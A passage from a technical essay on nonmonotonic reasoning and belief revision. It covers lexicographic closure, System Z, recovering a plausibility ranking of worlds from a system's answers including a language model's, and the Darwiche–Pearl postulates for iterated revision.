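| no | yes | either | penguins are birds; penguins do not fly | 2 | 2, 0 | 4 |

Lexicographic closure and these penalties both rank the world in which an ordinary penguin has wings as the single most plausible penguin world, so the system concludes that penguins have wings.

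The maximum entropy method provides an independent justification for the penalties 1 and 2. It chooses the probability distribution that satisfies the defaults while adding as little information as possible. Bourne and Parsons give each default a strength, which is the gap in rank between the lowest world that violates it and the lowest world that confirms it. If all four strengths are 1, their equations give these penalties. They also show that the conclusion that penguins have wings follows from this list for any positive strengths.

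Lexicographic closure amounts to a choice of penalties. Bourne and Parsons show that penalties give the same order of worlds as lexicographic closure if the penalty at each level is greater than the sum of all the penalties at lower levels. In this example, that means raising the penalty on each penguin rule from 2 to 3, and the list allows either value.

The choice of penalty can change what the system concludes about an unusual penguin. Suppose the system learns that Tweety is a penguin that either flies or has no wings. With penalty 3, the most plausible world is the one where Tweety is a flightless bird without wings, so the system concludes that Tweety doesn't fly. With penalty 2, that world and one where Tweety is a flying bird with wings are equally plausible, so the system draws no conclusion about whether Tweety flies.

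System Z also concludes that this penguin doesn't fly. Lehmann and Magidor propose that any reasonable method should draw at least the conclusions in the rational closure, which would rule out penalty 2. But the four rules don't determine whether two violations of bird rules are less surprising than one violation of a penguin rule. Bourne and Parsons object that lexicographic closure assumes an answer to such questions, with strengths that grow exponentially from level to level, and that Lehmann gives no reason for this in his arguments for the method. Their objection is persuasive, though assigning strengths directly requires someone to know them.

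Counting violated defaults also makes the wording of the list matter. Lehmann and Magidor prove that adding a conclusion of the rational closure to the list never changes the closure. Lexicographic closure lacks this property. From the two rules about Quakers and Republicans, it doesn't conclude whether a Republican Quaker who is a worker is a pacifist, but it does conclude that Quakers who are workers are pacifists. If we add that conclusion to the list, calling this person a non-pacifist violates two defaults, and calling them a pacifist violates only one. Lexicographic closure then concludes that they are a pacifist, even though the added default was already one of its conclusions.

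Komo and Beierle's System W avoids counting. At the highest level where two worlds violate different defaults, the first is more plausible only if the second violates every default the first does. System W also implies that penguins have wings, but the resulting relation need not come from any ranking. With the four rules, a flying penguin that is a bird is more plausible with wings than without, but neither version is comparable to a flightless penguin that isn't a bird. These three worlds form the pattern that makes Rational Monotonicity fail.

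### Same list, different answers

Two systems can therefore accept every rule on a list and still disagree about a case the list doesn't mention. When asked whether penguins have wings, a system that uses System Z gives no answer, and one that uses lexicographic closure answers yes. A third system could answer no. Suppose it gives rank 1 to the world where the penguin is a flightless bird without wings, rank 2 to the world where it is a flightless bird with wings, rank 3 to every other penguin world, and System Z's ranks to the rest. The lowest-ranked birds aren't penguins, so birds still normally fly and have wings. Penguins are still normally flightless birds.

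This third ranking is odd, but nothing on the list excludes it. We can rule it out by adding "penguins have wings", but the same problem then comes up for penguins' feathers. Someone who knows only which defaults a system accepts can predict the conclusions that follow from those defaults by the six rules. For any other conclusion, they have to know how the system decides cases the defaults leave open, or ask it.

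### The cost of computing an answer

System Z can be computed without listing every possible world. For n defaults, Lehmann and Magidor's algorithm runs at most about n rounds of at most n + 1 consistency checks each, so the number of checks grows at most with n². Each check is a propositional satisfiability problem, which may be hard in the worst case but is often manageable with modern solvers. If the defaults and the question use only Horn sentences, the whole computation takes polynomial time. In *New Tractable Cases in Default Reasoning from Conditional Knowledge Bases*, Eiter and Lukasiewicz extend this result for System Z to a class of lists that allows some use of "or". They also show that lexicographic closure and the maximum entropy method are tractable for a class of lists they call feedback-free-Horn.

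For c-representations, the amount of computation depends on whether we choose one set of penalties or accept only conclusions that hold under all such sets. The second option, skeptical c-inference, avoids an arbitrary choice but requires solving a complex constraint problem. Komo and Beierle report that it can require considering penalties as large as 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n defaults, which is more than 500 million for thirty defaults. By comparison, they describe System W as just as tractable as System Z.

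Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer (2026) compute rational closure with a general-purpose solver in *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming*. Their program tries different levels for the defaults, rejects assignments that lead to contradictions, and keeps the one with the lowest levels. They report that it runs faster than InfOCF, an existing solver for this kind of reasoning. However, the premise and conclusion of a question must each be a basic sentence or its negation. For example, the program can answer whether penguins fly, but it can't take "a penguin that either flies or has no wings" as a premise.

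## Can a ranking be recovered from a system's answers?

A list of stated defaults is consistent with many rankings, so an observer who wants to know which one a system follows has to ask it about particular cases. If the system's conclusions come from a ranking, the observer can find it by asking about two worlds at a time, without access to how the system works.

### Comparing worlds two at a time

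An observer can use the same comparison as Katsuno and Mendelzon's proof. The observer tells the system only that one of two worlds, w and v, is actual. If the system concludes that one of them is actual, the observer places that world below the other. If it concludes neither, the observer ties them. The observer does this for every pair, starting afresh each time so that earlier questions don't become part of the information.

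In the penguin example, the sparrow and ostrich worlds differ only in whether Tweety flies. The observer tells the system that Tweety is a bird and not a penguin, and asks whether Tweety flies. The system answers yes, so the sparrow world ranks below the ostrich world. The ostrich and ordinary penguin worlds tie, because the system draws no conclusion about whether a flightless bird is a penguin.

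The answers determine a single ranking if the system's default inference relation is rational and the system concludes a contradiction only from a contradiction. By Lehmann and Magidor's theorem, some ranking yields the relation. That ranking includes every world, because if it left out a world w, the system would conclude a contradiction on learning that w is the actual world.

Only one ranking yields the relation. With finitely many basic sentences, for any two worlds w and v, some sentence is true in exactly those two. If a ranking that yields the relation puts w below v, the system concludes from this sentence that w is actual. If the ranking ties them, the system concludes neither that w is actual nor that v is. Two rankings that yield the same relation must therefore order every pair of worlds the same way.

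*Non-characterizability in belief revision* (Turán and Yaggie, 2018) uses this step to show that only one partial order can produce a given set of revisions. *Characterization of Logic Program Revision as an Extension of Propositional Revision* (Schwind and Inoue, 2015) states the one-to-one correspondence between AGM revision and faithful rankings. The answers give only the order of the worlds, because finding the distances between levels takes a series of revisions.

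If the system treats some worlds as impossible, the observer needs to ask one more question about each world. The observer tells the system that this world is the actual one, and leaves the world out of the ranking if the system concludes a contradiction.

### The number of questions

Eight worlds form 28 pairs, but transitivity lets the observer skip some of them. Merge sort splits the worlds into two halves, sorts each half in the same way, and then merges them by repeatedly comparing the lowest world left in each. It needs at most 17 comparisons. Any method that asks only about pairs needs at least 13 in the worst case, because twelve questions with three possible answers each can distinguish at most 3¹² = 531,441 cases, and there are 545,835 rankings.

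| Basic sentences | Worlds | Pairs | Most comparisons by merge sort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 17 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 9,217 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 550 billion | about 20 million |

At one question per second, 20 million comparisons would take about 230 days. If the system gave a stray answer to one question in a thousand, about 20,000 comparisons would be wrong. With a vocabulary this large, an observer would have to assume that the ranking has a simple form, such as a sum of penalties for violating defaults from a short list, and estimate the penalties. A wrong prediction might then mean only that the assumed form is wrong.

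The ranking can be recovered more quickly if the system can list every world it still considers possible. With no information, the system with the penguin ranking lists the sparrow, the bat and the stone. On learning that none of these is actual, it lists the ostrich and the ordinary penguin. On learning that none of the five is actual, it lists the remaining three worlds. This recovers the whole ranking in three inputs, although each requires a much longer answer.

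### Testing the recovered ranking

An observer who uses merge sort to choose questions never asks one whose answer already follows from earlier answers. The procedure therefore produces a ranking from any set of answers, even random ones. To find out whether the system follows a ranking, the observer has to ask questions that were not used to build the ranking.

Asking about the pairs that merge sort skipped is a first test of whether the system's answers fit a ranking. Random answers to all 28 questions would fit some ranking about once in 42 million tries. A second test uses the 219 logically distinct inputs that are true in three or more worlds. The recovered ranking predicts what the system will conclude from each. No other ranking fits the answers about pairs, so if the system's answers are stable, a single wrong prediction rules out every ranking.

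Answers about pairs can sometimes rule out a ranking. In the green bird example, the system places x below y but can't decide between x and z, or between y and z. A ranking that places x below y can't tie z with both. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) studies belief revision based on looser orderings, including interval orders. In an interval order, each world has a range of plausibility, and one world is below another only if its whole range is below the other's. The range of z could overlap those of both x and y, so an interval order fits the answers.

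In other cases the answers about pairs fit a ranking, but the full set of answers does not. The detective in the earlier example rules out Carl when Ann, Bob and Carl are all suspects, but leaves "Ann or Carl" and "Bob or Carl" open. If the detective also leaves "Ann or Bob" open, the recovered ranking ties all three suspects. That ranking wrongly implies that the detective will conclude nothing about Carl when all three are suspects. No ranking fits all of the detective's answers, but an observer who asked only about pairs could not have discovered this.

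With a larger vocabulary, an observer can try only a sample of inputs. If a ranking's answers differ from the system's on 1 per cent of a large collection of questions, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those questions.

An observer may have answers to only a few inputs, none of them about pairs of worlds. In *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision*, Bonanno (2019) recalls his earlier theorem that such answers can be part of a full AGM revision function exactly when some ranking reproduces them. World w counts as at least as plausible as world v if the system ever kept w after learning something true in both. If a chain of these comparisons makes v at least as plausible as w, but the system once kept w and excluded v after learning something true in both, no ranking fits. Otherwise, one does.

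For instance, suppose a detective concludes "Ann" from "Ann or Bob", "Bob" from "Bob or Carl", and "Carl" from "Ann, Carl or Dan". The first two answers imply that Ann is at least as plausible as Carl, but the third implies that Carl is strictly more plausible than Ann. No ranking fits all three answers, and the observer can tell this without asking what the detective concludes from "Ann or Carl".

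### The parallel with choice theory

Economists had already studied a similar problem about preferences. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) trace the theory of revealed preference to Paul Samuelson's work on consumers, and describe how Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and others extended it to choices from any set of options. The theory asks when a person's choices could all come from one preference ordering. To apply it to inference, we treat possible worlds as options. The available options are the worlds that fit the information, and the chosen ones are those the system still considers possible.

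In *Nonmonotonic Logics and Semantics*, Lehmann explains the conditions on choice with the example of an estate agent who lists the best apartments in Paris. The client then adds that the apartment must be on the Left Bank. Any Left Bank apartment on the first list should also be on the second. If every apartment on the first list was already on the Left Bank, the second should add nothing. A stronger condition holds if the agent grades every apartment and lists those with the top grade. In that case, the second list contains only apartments from the first, as long as the first included at least one on the Left Bank.

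The table matches these conditions to rules of inference. It draws on Lehmann and on a list in Koons's *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* (2025).

| Condition on choice | What it requires | Rule of inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sen's α | An option chosen from a menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. | Conditionalization |
| Aizerman's condition | Removing only rejected options adds nothing to the choice. | Cautious Monotonicity |
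| Sen's γ | An option chosen from each of two menus is chosen from the combined menu. | Whatever the system concludes from "φ or ψ" follows from its conclusions from φ and from ψ taken together. |
| Arrow's condition, in part | If a smaller menu keeps any of the chosen options, the choice from it includes no others. | Rational Monotonicity |

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) recounts two theorems about when choices fit an ordering. Sen proved in 1971 that choices come from some relation between pairs of options if and only if they satisfy conditions α and γ. Arrow proved in 1959 that they come from a complete and transitive relation, that is, a ranking, if and only if they satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. Applied to worlds, the axiom requires that if a system keeps w after learning something true in both w and v, it must also keep w whenever it learns something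 else true in both and keeps v.

The detective who always leaves pairs open violates γ, because he keeps Carl as a suspect when considering each pair but rules him out when considering all three people. Lehmann shows that ordering the worlds themselves, as Shoham did, always produces choices that satisfy γ, so the detective's conclusions need a model with two states for Carl's world.

Lehmann doesn't regard γ as a requirement of good reasoning. His example is an agent that always lists the ten best apartments in some part of Paris. An apartment on the Île de la Cité, between the two banks, might make the top ten for the island and the Left Bank, and also for the island and the Right Bank, but not for the whole city. The detective might be reasoning similarly, suspecting Ann most, then Bob, then Carl, and always keeping two suspects under consideration. The detective would then be using a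 ranking, but no ranking would reproduce the conclusions, because the definition of default conclusions keeps only the most plausible worlds. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that a system contains no ranking.

A violation of α looks harder to excuse, but it can be reasonable when the list of options carries information. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) gives an example in which someone chooses the blueberry from an apple, a blueberry and a cherry, but chooses the apple when only the apple and the blueberry are available. A detective would do the same by concluding that Bob committed a theft when the suspects are Ann, Bob and Carl, but that Ann did when the suspects are only Ann and Bob. If Carl works only at night, his name on the list suggests that the theft happened at night, when Bob is more often in the building than Ann. The worlds would then have to describe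 what the detective has heard as well as who committed the theft.

Hans Rott built a general theory on this parallel in *Change, Choice and Inference* (2001), which treats drawing inferences and changing beliefs as kinds of rational choice. Lindström's *A Semantic Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* also uses theorems about revealed preference to derive orderings of states from default inferences. According to Wheeler's *Review of Hans Rott's Change, Choice and Inference*, Rott holds that underlying preferences guarantee coherent choices. The example of the detective with two suspects shows that this guarantee also requires the reasoner to keep the best options and no others.

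In *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief* (1999), Rott calls what the full AGM theory adds to its six basic postulates "dispositional coherence", and develops a theory that doesn't require it. The two additional postulates connect a system's responses to different inputs, and questions held back from the recovery procedure check those connections. This kind of coherence is hard to observe in people because they can't forget one piece of news before hearing another. An observer can restart an AI system from the same state as often as necessary, so the procedure suits AI systems better than it suits people.

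### When the answers vary

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Asking each question many times and taking the majority answer does not always produce a ranking, because majorities can contain a cycle even if every individual answer comes from a ranking. Suppose that, for each question, the system uses one of these three rankings with equal probability.

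| Ranking | Most plausible culprit | Next | Least plausible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first | Ann | Bob | Carl |
| second | Bob | Carl | Ann |
| third | Carl | Ann | Bob |

Given that it was Ann or Bob, the system concludes "Ann" two times out of three, when it uses the first or third ranking. Given "Bob or Carl", it concludes "Bob" two times out of three, and given "Ann or Carl", it concludes "Carl" two times out of three. By majority, Ann is more plausible than Bob, Bob than Carl, and Carl than Ann, which forms a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections in the eighteenth century. Setting the system to always give its most probable answer removes the variation but not the cycle, because the most probable answer here is the majority answer.

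The observer could instead count only the conclusions that the system draws in every sample. If each sample follows some ranking, these unanimous conclusions contain no cycle and obey the six rules of Kraus and colleagues. They may still violate Rational Monotonicity, as in Stalnaker's composers example. Lehmann cites a theorem by Aizerman and Malishevski. It implies that, with finitely many worlds, pooling several orderings in this way can produce any pattern of choice that satisfies α and Aizerman's condition.

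The detective's pattern is one of these. Suppose a detective wavers between two rankings, one with Ann first, then Carl, then Bob, and the other with Bob first, then Carl, then Ann. The rankings disagree about every pair, so no conclusion about a pair is unanimous. But neither ranking puts Carl first, so the detective always concludes that Carl is innocent when all three are suspects. The detective who has one ranking and always keeps two suspects reaches the same conclusions. Individual samples distinguish the two detectives, because the wavering one always names someone when given a pair and the other never does.

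A more ambitious approach is to estimate how often the system uses each ranking. Answers about pairs of worlds may not be enough for this. If the system uses a strict ranking half the time and its reverse the other half, it splits evenly on every pair, no matter which ranking it is. A question about three worlds provides more information, because the system never picks the one ranked in the middle.

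Variation in the system's answers also limits how well any ranking can predict them. If the most common answer to each question turns up 90 per cent of the time, no ranking can predict more than 90 per cent of individual answers correctly. A ranking that comes close to this limit predicts well, even though many of its predictions are wrong.

### Wording and unmentioned facts

The recovery procedure assumes Extensionality, so that wording makes no difference. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, regards real-life violations of the AGM postulates as irrational. That is reasonable in a theory of how beliefs should be revised, but a description of an actual system has to cover its irrational responses too.

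The observer can describe the ostrich and ordinary penguin worlds together as "Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly" or "Tweety is a flightless bird, and either is or isn't a penguin". The two sentences are logically equivalent, but only the second mentions penguins. If a system concludes "penguin" from the second and nothing from the first, the observer will recover a different ranking from each. The observer can try several wordings, with the alternatives in both orders, and treat the differences as another source of variation. They could also include the wording in the description of each world, but a ranking with a separate place for every wording can't be used to predict the system's answer to a new one.

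The ranking an observer can recover also depends on the form of the answer. If the system has to name one of the two worlds, it breaks every tie, and the observer can recover only one of the 40,320 rankings of eight worlds that have no ties. If the system is so cautious that it never names either world, the recovered ranking ties all eight. That ranking is wrong if the system still concludes that Tweety flies when it learns that Tweety is a bird.

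Some systems may reject what the observer tells them. A system told that Tweety is a penguin but not a bird may reply that all penguins are birds. Bonanno's theory allows for this by dividing information into three kinds. The system accepts credible information and ignores rejected information. Allowable information makes it stop believing the opposite but doesn't make it believe the information. In his example, a detective has dismissed a suspect because of her impeccable past. When new evidence points to her, the detective considers her a possible culprit but doesn't conclude that she is guilty. If a system rejects the information that one of two worlds is actual, its answer doesn't show which of them it finds more plausible.

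Ordinary information also leaves most facts unmentioned, whereas a question comparing two worlds with twenty basic sentences has to cover all twenty. A system may respond to such a question differently from how it responds in normal use. Natural questions avoid this problem but reveal less. If a system learns that Tweety is a penguin and concludes that Tweety is a flightless bird, the ordinary penguin must rank below the other three penguin worlds. We can't tell from this answer how those three compare with one another or with the bat.

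Using only a few basic sentences keeps the descriptions short, and if no ranking fits the system's conclusions in this small vocabulary, none fits in a larger vocabulary that includes it. This is because any ranking that reproduces the conclusions in the larger vocabulary can be turned into one for the smaller by giving each less detailed world the lowest rank among the detailed worlds it covers. Finding a ranking in the small vocabulary doesn't guarantee that one exists in the larger.

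A search for papers since January 2025 found no study that had reconstructed a full ranking of worlds from a language model's answers. The search was narrow, so such a study may exist. For a small vocabulary, the number of questions needed is manageable. Three basic sentences give eight possible worlds, and asking about all 28 pairs of worlds in both orders, with five wordings and twenty samples of each, takes 5,600 questions.

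## What does a ranking leave open when several revisions follow one another?

The recovery procedure restarts the system before each question. In ordinary use, a system learns one thing after another, and its initial ranking doesn't determine what it will believe at the end. After each revision, the AGM postulates put the worlds that fit the new belief set at the bottom of the new ranking, but they don't limit how the system orders the others.

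For example, when a system with the penguin ranking learns that Tweety is a penguin, the only world that fits its new beliefs is the one where Tweety is an ordinary penguin. Any ranking with that world alone at the bottom is faithful to the new belief set, and there are 47,293 ways to arrange the other seven worlds above it.

The arrangement doesn't matter if the next piece of information is consistent with the new beliefs, because the system then simply adds it. But if it contradicts them, the postulates don't connect the two revisions, as *When is an Example a Counterexample?* points out. Suppose the system now learns that Tweety flies. AGM allows it to keep believing that Tweety is a penguin, to reject this, or to suspend judgment.

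### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argue that the AGM postulates are too weak to preserve a system's conditional beliefs, or what it would conclude if it learned something further, so they add four more postulates. In the table, the system learns φ and then ψ, and a φ-world is a world in which φ is true.

| Postulate | Requirement on beliefs | Requirement on the ranking after learning φ |
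| --- | --- | --- |
| DP1 | If ψ implies φ, the system ends with the same beliefs as if it had learned only ψ. | The order among φ-worlds stays the same. |
| DP2 | If ψ contradicts φ, the system ends with the same beliefs as if it had learned only ψ. | The order among the other worlds stays the same. |
| DP3 | If learning only ψ would lead the system to believe φ, it believes φ at the end. | A φ-world that was more plausible than another world stays more plausible. |
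| DP4 | If learning only ψ would not lead the system to believe ¬φ, it doesn't believe ¬φ at the end. | A φ-world that was at least as plausible as another world stays at least as plausible. |

Comparing worlds two at a time shows why the last two columns match. If φ is true in two worlds, the information that one of them is actual implies φ, so by DP1 the system responds to that information the same way before and after learning φ. That response shows how the system orders the two worlds, so their order can't have changed. DP2 likewise preserves the order of two worlds in which φ is false. If φ is true in only one of the two worlds, DP3 and DP4 prevent that world from becoming less plausible relative to the other.

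Learning φ therefore divides the worlds into two blocks, each of which keeps its internal order. The φ-worlds can only become more plausible relative to the rest. In the penguin example, this leaves five of the 47,293 rankings. The three unusual penguin worlds (the flying penguin and the two penguins that aren't birds) must stay tied, and the ostrich must stay above the sparrow, the bat and the stone. The unusual penguins can be below the sparrow, level with it, between it and the ostrich, level with the ostrich, or above the ostrich.

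The postulates have to apply to epistemic states, such as rankings, because DP2 conflicts with AGM if revision depends only on the belief set. Suppose one system believes that lamp B is on and has no view about lamp A, while another has no view about either. Both learn that both lamps are on, so they now have the same belief set. Then both learn that A is off. DP2 requires the first system to keep believing that B is on and the second to have no view about B. No rule that depends only on the belief set can give both results. Darwiche and Pearl's original 1994 version had this problem, which they corrected in 1997.

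### Four ways to build the next ranking

Natural revision, proposed by Craig Boutilier, changes as little of the ranking as possible. It moves the most plausible φ-worlds to the bottom and keeps the other worlds in the same order. Some authors call it minimal revision or conservative upgrade.

Lexicographic revision, also called radical upgrade, puts every world in which φ is true below every world in which φ is false and keeps the order within each group. Aravanis uses it to model the training of a simple kind of neural network.

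*Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011) defines restrained revision, which also moves the most plausible φ-worlds to the bottom of the ranking. Among the remaining worlds, it keeps every strict preference and breaks ties between φ-worlds and worlds where φ is false by putting the φ-worlds lower.

Spohn's conditioning applies to ranking functions and needs a number n for how firmly the system is to believe φ. It shifts the φ-worlds down together until the lowest is at 0, and shifts the other worlds together until the lowest is at n:

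κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(φ) if φ is true in w,

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(not φ) + n if φ is false in w.

The table shows what each method does when the system learns that Tweety is a penguin. Natural and restrained revision give the same result, because no world in which Tweety is an unusual penguin was tied with a world in which Tweety isn't a penguin.

| Worlds | Initial rank | Natural or restrained | Lexicographic | Spohn, n = 1 |
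| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary penguin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sparrow, bat, stone | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ostrich | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| three unusual penguins | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

At this point the system believes, under all the methods, that Tweety is a bird, is a penguin and doesn't fly. Then it learns that Tweety flies. After natural revision, the lowest worlds in which Tweety flies are the sparrow and bat worlds, so the system concludes that Tweety isn't a penguin. After lexicographic revision, the lowest are the two flying-penguin worlds, so the system still believes that Tweety is a penguin but no longer has a view about whether it is a bird. With Spohn's method and n = 1, all four of these worlds are tied, so the system suspends judgment about whether Tweety is a penguin.

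Natural revision gives up "penguin" because the system initially ranked a flying penguin as more surprising than a sparrow or a bat. Learning "penguin" promoted only the ordinary penguin and left that comparison unchanged. Lexicographic revision keeps everything the system has just learned if the next piece of information is consistent with it. This is sensible if both pieces come from a zookeeper, but less so if "penguin" was a stranger's guess. Spohn's n can represent this difference in reliability. With n = 2, his method produces exactly the lexicographic column, and the system keeps "penguin".

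Natural revision can also discard what the system has just learned, even when the next message is consistent with it. Suppose the system with the original ranking first learns that Tweety flies, and then that Tweety is a penguin but not a bird. The two worlds that fit the second message were tied at the start, and natural revision leaves them tied, so the system believes neither that Tweety flies nor that he doesn't. Restrained and lexicographic revision both break the tie in favor of the world where Tweety flies, so the system still believes that he does.

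Natural revision satisfies all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates, so ruling it out takes a further postulate. Thielscher and Son state one, called Independence, in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*. It requires the system to believe φ after learning φ and then ψ, unless learning only ψ would lead it to believe ¬φ. Booth and Meyer argue that Darwiche and Pearl's own case against natural revision leads to a narrower class of "admissible" methods, which never completely ignore the previous input.

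Under Spohn's method, even the complete order of the worlds isn't enough to predict the result. Suppose we raise the three unusual penguins from rank 2 to rank 5, which leaves the order unchanged. If the system learns "penguin" with n = 2, the sparrow and the bat are again at rank 2, but the flying penguins are now at rank 4. If it then learns that Tweety flies, it gives up "penguin", which it kept under the original ranks. In *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Booth and Chandler note that most proposals for supplementing Darwiche and Pearl's postulates identify a belief state with an ordering of worlds, and that critics consider this assumption too strong. Spohn's method gives one reason to agree with them.

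### Stalnaker's coins

In the lamp example, the system that began with no views learned that both lamps were on, and then that A was off. DP2 makes it stop believing that B is on, which is strange because the correction concerned only A. Parikh's condition requires the system to keep that belief, because the belief set divides into a part about A and a part about B.

Stalnaker (2008), in *Iterated Belief Revision*, criticizes several such constraints. His example against DP2 concerns two fair coins in separate boxes. Alice reports that coin 1 is heads, and Bert that coin 2 is heads. Carla and Dora, who are more reliable, then contradict them. Carla reports that coin 1 is tails, and Dora that coin 2 is tails. Finally Elmer, the most reliable witness, reports that coin 1 is heads. It seems obvious that we should now believe coin 1 is heads and coin 2 is tails, since Elmer said nothing about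 coin 2.

But "coin 1 is heads" contradicts "both coins are tails". Under DP2, we must therefore believe that both coins are heads, as we would have if Carla and Dora had never spoken. Stalnaker objects that the postulate requires us to "take back the totality of any information that is overturned", even though only part of it may be wrong.

*When is an Example a Counterexample?* replies that the example leaves out how the witnesses' reports are related. It models the reports as well as the coins, and makes false reports very unlikely, especially from the later witnesses. We can restate its calculation in ranks by having a false report add 1 to a world's rank if it comes from Alice or Bert, 2 if from Carla or Dora, and 3 if from Elmer. We then subtract the same amount from every world's rank so that the lowest is 0.

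| Coin 1, coin 2 | After Alice and Bert | After Carla and Dora | After Elmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| heads, heads | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| heads, tails | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| tails, heads | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| tails, tails | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The model gives the answer Stalnaker wants without violating DP2. The system learns that Carla said "tails" and that Elmer said "heads". These two facts are consistent, so DP2 doesn't apply.

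The same paper shows that a different assumption about the witnesses leads to the other answer. If Carla and Dora tend to be wrong together, then Elmer's correction of Carla is also a reason to doubt Dora, and we should go back to believing that both coins are heads. The paper also concedes that these models may not be truly dynamic, since they only condition on reports that were in the model from the start.

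The reply works as a defense of DP2 when the worlds describe who said what, but not when they describe only the coins. Accepting it therefore means largely accepting Stalnaker's main point that little of substance can be said about repeated revision without representing information about one's sources.

The result can also depend on what counts as one piece of information. Suppose that after Alice's and Bert's reports the two-heads world is ranked lowest and the other three are tied. Carla and Dora then report that coin 1 and coin 2 are tails, and a final report says that coin 1 is heads. If the system takes in "both coins are tails" as a single input, lexicographic revision ends with both coins heads. If it takes in Carla's and Dora's reports one after the other, in either order, it ends with coin 1 heads and coin 2 tails, as Stalnaker thinks it should. People designing multi-step tests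 of language models face the same choice, because one message can contain several facts.

### Which methods find the truth?

We can also judge a revision method by whether it eventually leads to true beliefs. Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets studied lexicographic revision, natural revision (which they call minimal) and conditioning in this way. Conditioning here means deleting every world that conflicts with an observation, which differs from Spohn's method. The system receives an endless series of true observations that eventually includes every truth it can observe. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the actual world and keeps that conclusion from then on.

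A revision method is universal if, given a suitable initial ranking, it solves every problem that any method can solve. According to Aravanis's summary of the results, conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal under suitable assumptions, but minimal revision is not.

A case with three worlds shows how minimal revision can fail. At least one of two lamps is on, and the system's sensor can report that a lamp is on but never that one is off. The problem is solvable, because the system can believe that a lamp is off until the sensor reports that it is on.

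With minimal revision, the system must start by ranking "only A is on" as more plausible than "both are on". If only A is on, every report will be "A is on", and without that initial ranking these reports would never lead the system to exclude "both are on". It must rank "only B is on" as more plausible than "both are on" for the same reason. Now suppose both are on. Each report of A makes "only A" the most plausible world, and each report of B does the same for "only B". "Both" is never the most plausible world that fits a report, so the system never promotes it and alternates forever between two false beliefs.

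Lexicographic revision avoids this. After the report about A, it ranks the two worlds where A is on as more plausible than "only B", so when the report about B arrives, "both" is the most plausible world that fits it. Conditioning also avoids this, because it deletes "only B" after the report about A and "only A" after the report about B.

Minimal revision does better when the system can observe more. Aravanis cites later work by Baccini and colleagues, who found that minimal revision is universal in finite settings where the system can observe the negation of anything it can observe. In the lamp example, the sensor could also report when a lamp is off.

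These results are a better reason to prefer lexicographic to natural revision than intuitions about flying penguins. But they assume the system never observes anything false. After a single false report, conditioning permanently deletes the actual world. Lexicographic revision keeps that world and can promote it again later, but until then it accepts the false report as readily as a true one.

### Measuring the distance between levels

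If the distances between levels affect later revisions, an observer needs a way to find them. Questions asked from the initial state reveal only the order of the worlds, so they can't distinguish a system that ranks worlds with unusual penguins at 2 from one that ranks them at 5.

*The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Hild and Spohn, 2008) shows that repeated contraction can reveal the distances between ranks. Contraction means giving up a belief without accepting its negation. In ranking theory, a system that gives up its belief in φ lowers the ranks of all worlds where φ is false by the same amount, until the lowest is 0, and leaves the other ranks unchanged.

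Suppose the system with the original penguin ranking gives up its belief that Tweety isn't a penguin. The ordinary penguin moves from rank 1 to 0 and the unusual penguins from 2 to 1, which is also the ostrich's rank. If the system then gives up its belief that Tweety is neither an ostrich nor a flying penguin that is a bird, it will consider both possible. If the unusual penguins had started at rank 5, they would have moved only to 4, and the system would consider only the ostrich of these two possible.

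Together, the two contractions compare the flying penguin's rank with the sum of the ordinary penguin's and the ostrich's. The ordinary-penguin and ostrich worlds have the same rank, so a tie shows that the flying penguin's rank is exactly twice theirs. An observer can build a scale from such comparisons, much as someone can use a balance to find that one object weighs as much as two others.

Hild and Spohn prove that a system's pattern of repeated contractions determines its ranking function up to multiplication by a constant. The ratios between ranks are therefore meaningful, but the unit is arbitrary, since doubling every rank changes none of the system's responses.

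If there are only a few worlds, an observer may run out of comparisons before finding the exact ratios. Each contraction that changes the ranking moves at least one more world to rank 0, where it stays, so a system with eight worlds can change at most seven times before the observer has to restart it. If the flying penguins are at a high rank, the observer may learn only that they are more than twice as surprising as the ostrich.

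It is also hard to get an actual system to contract, which means giving up a belief without adopting a new one. An observer could tell the system that the source of a belief was unreliable, but the system may draw other conclusions from this, or doubt the belief without giving it up. The observer could instead give the system new information to revise by, but wouldn't know how firmly the system had accepted it.

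## Can a system's probabilities supply the ranking?

The recovery procedure uses only a system's conclusions, but a language model also assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. An observer can therefore tell it that Tweety is a bird, ask whether Tweety flies, and read off the probability of "yes". If these numbers obey the laws of probability, we can treat them as coming from one distribution P over possible worlds. The simplest way to get conclusions from P is to choose a threshold t and say that φ |~ ψ holds when P(ψ | φ), the probability of ψ given φ, is at least t. The philosopher Richard Foley gave the name "Lockean thesis" to the idea that it is rational to believe whatever is probable enough.

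### Thresholds and the lottery

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the system assigns these probabilities to the states of two lamps, B and C.

| Lamp B | Lamp C | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| on | on | 0.62 |
| on | off | 0.19 |
| off | on | 0.19 |
| off | off | 0 |

The probability that B is on is 0.62 + 0.19 = 0.81, and it is the same for C. The system therefore believes that B is on and believes that C is on. But it violates And because it doesn't believe that both are on, which has a probability of only 0.62.

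It also violates Cautious Monotonicity, and neither failure can occur with a ranking. If the system learns that B is on, which it already believed, the probability that C is on falls to 0.62/0.81, or about 0.77, and the system stops believing that C is on.

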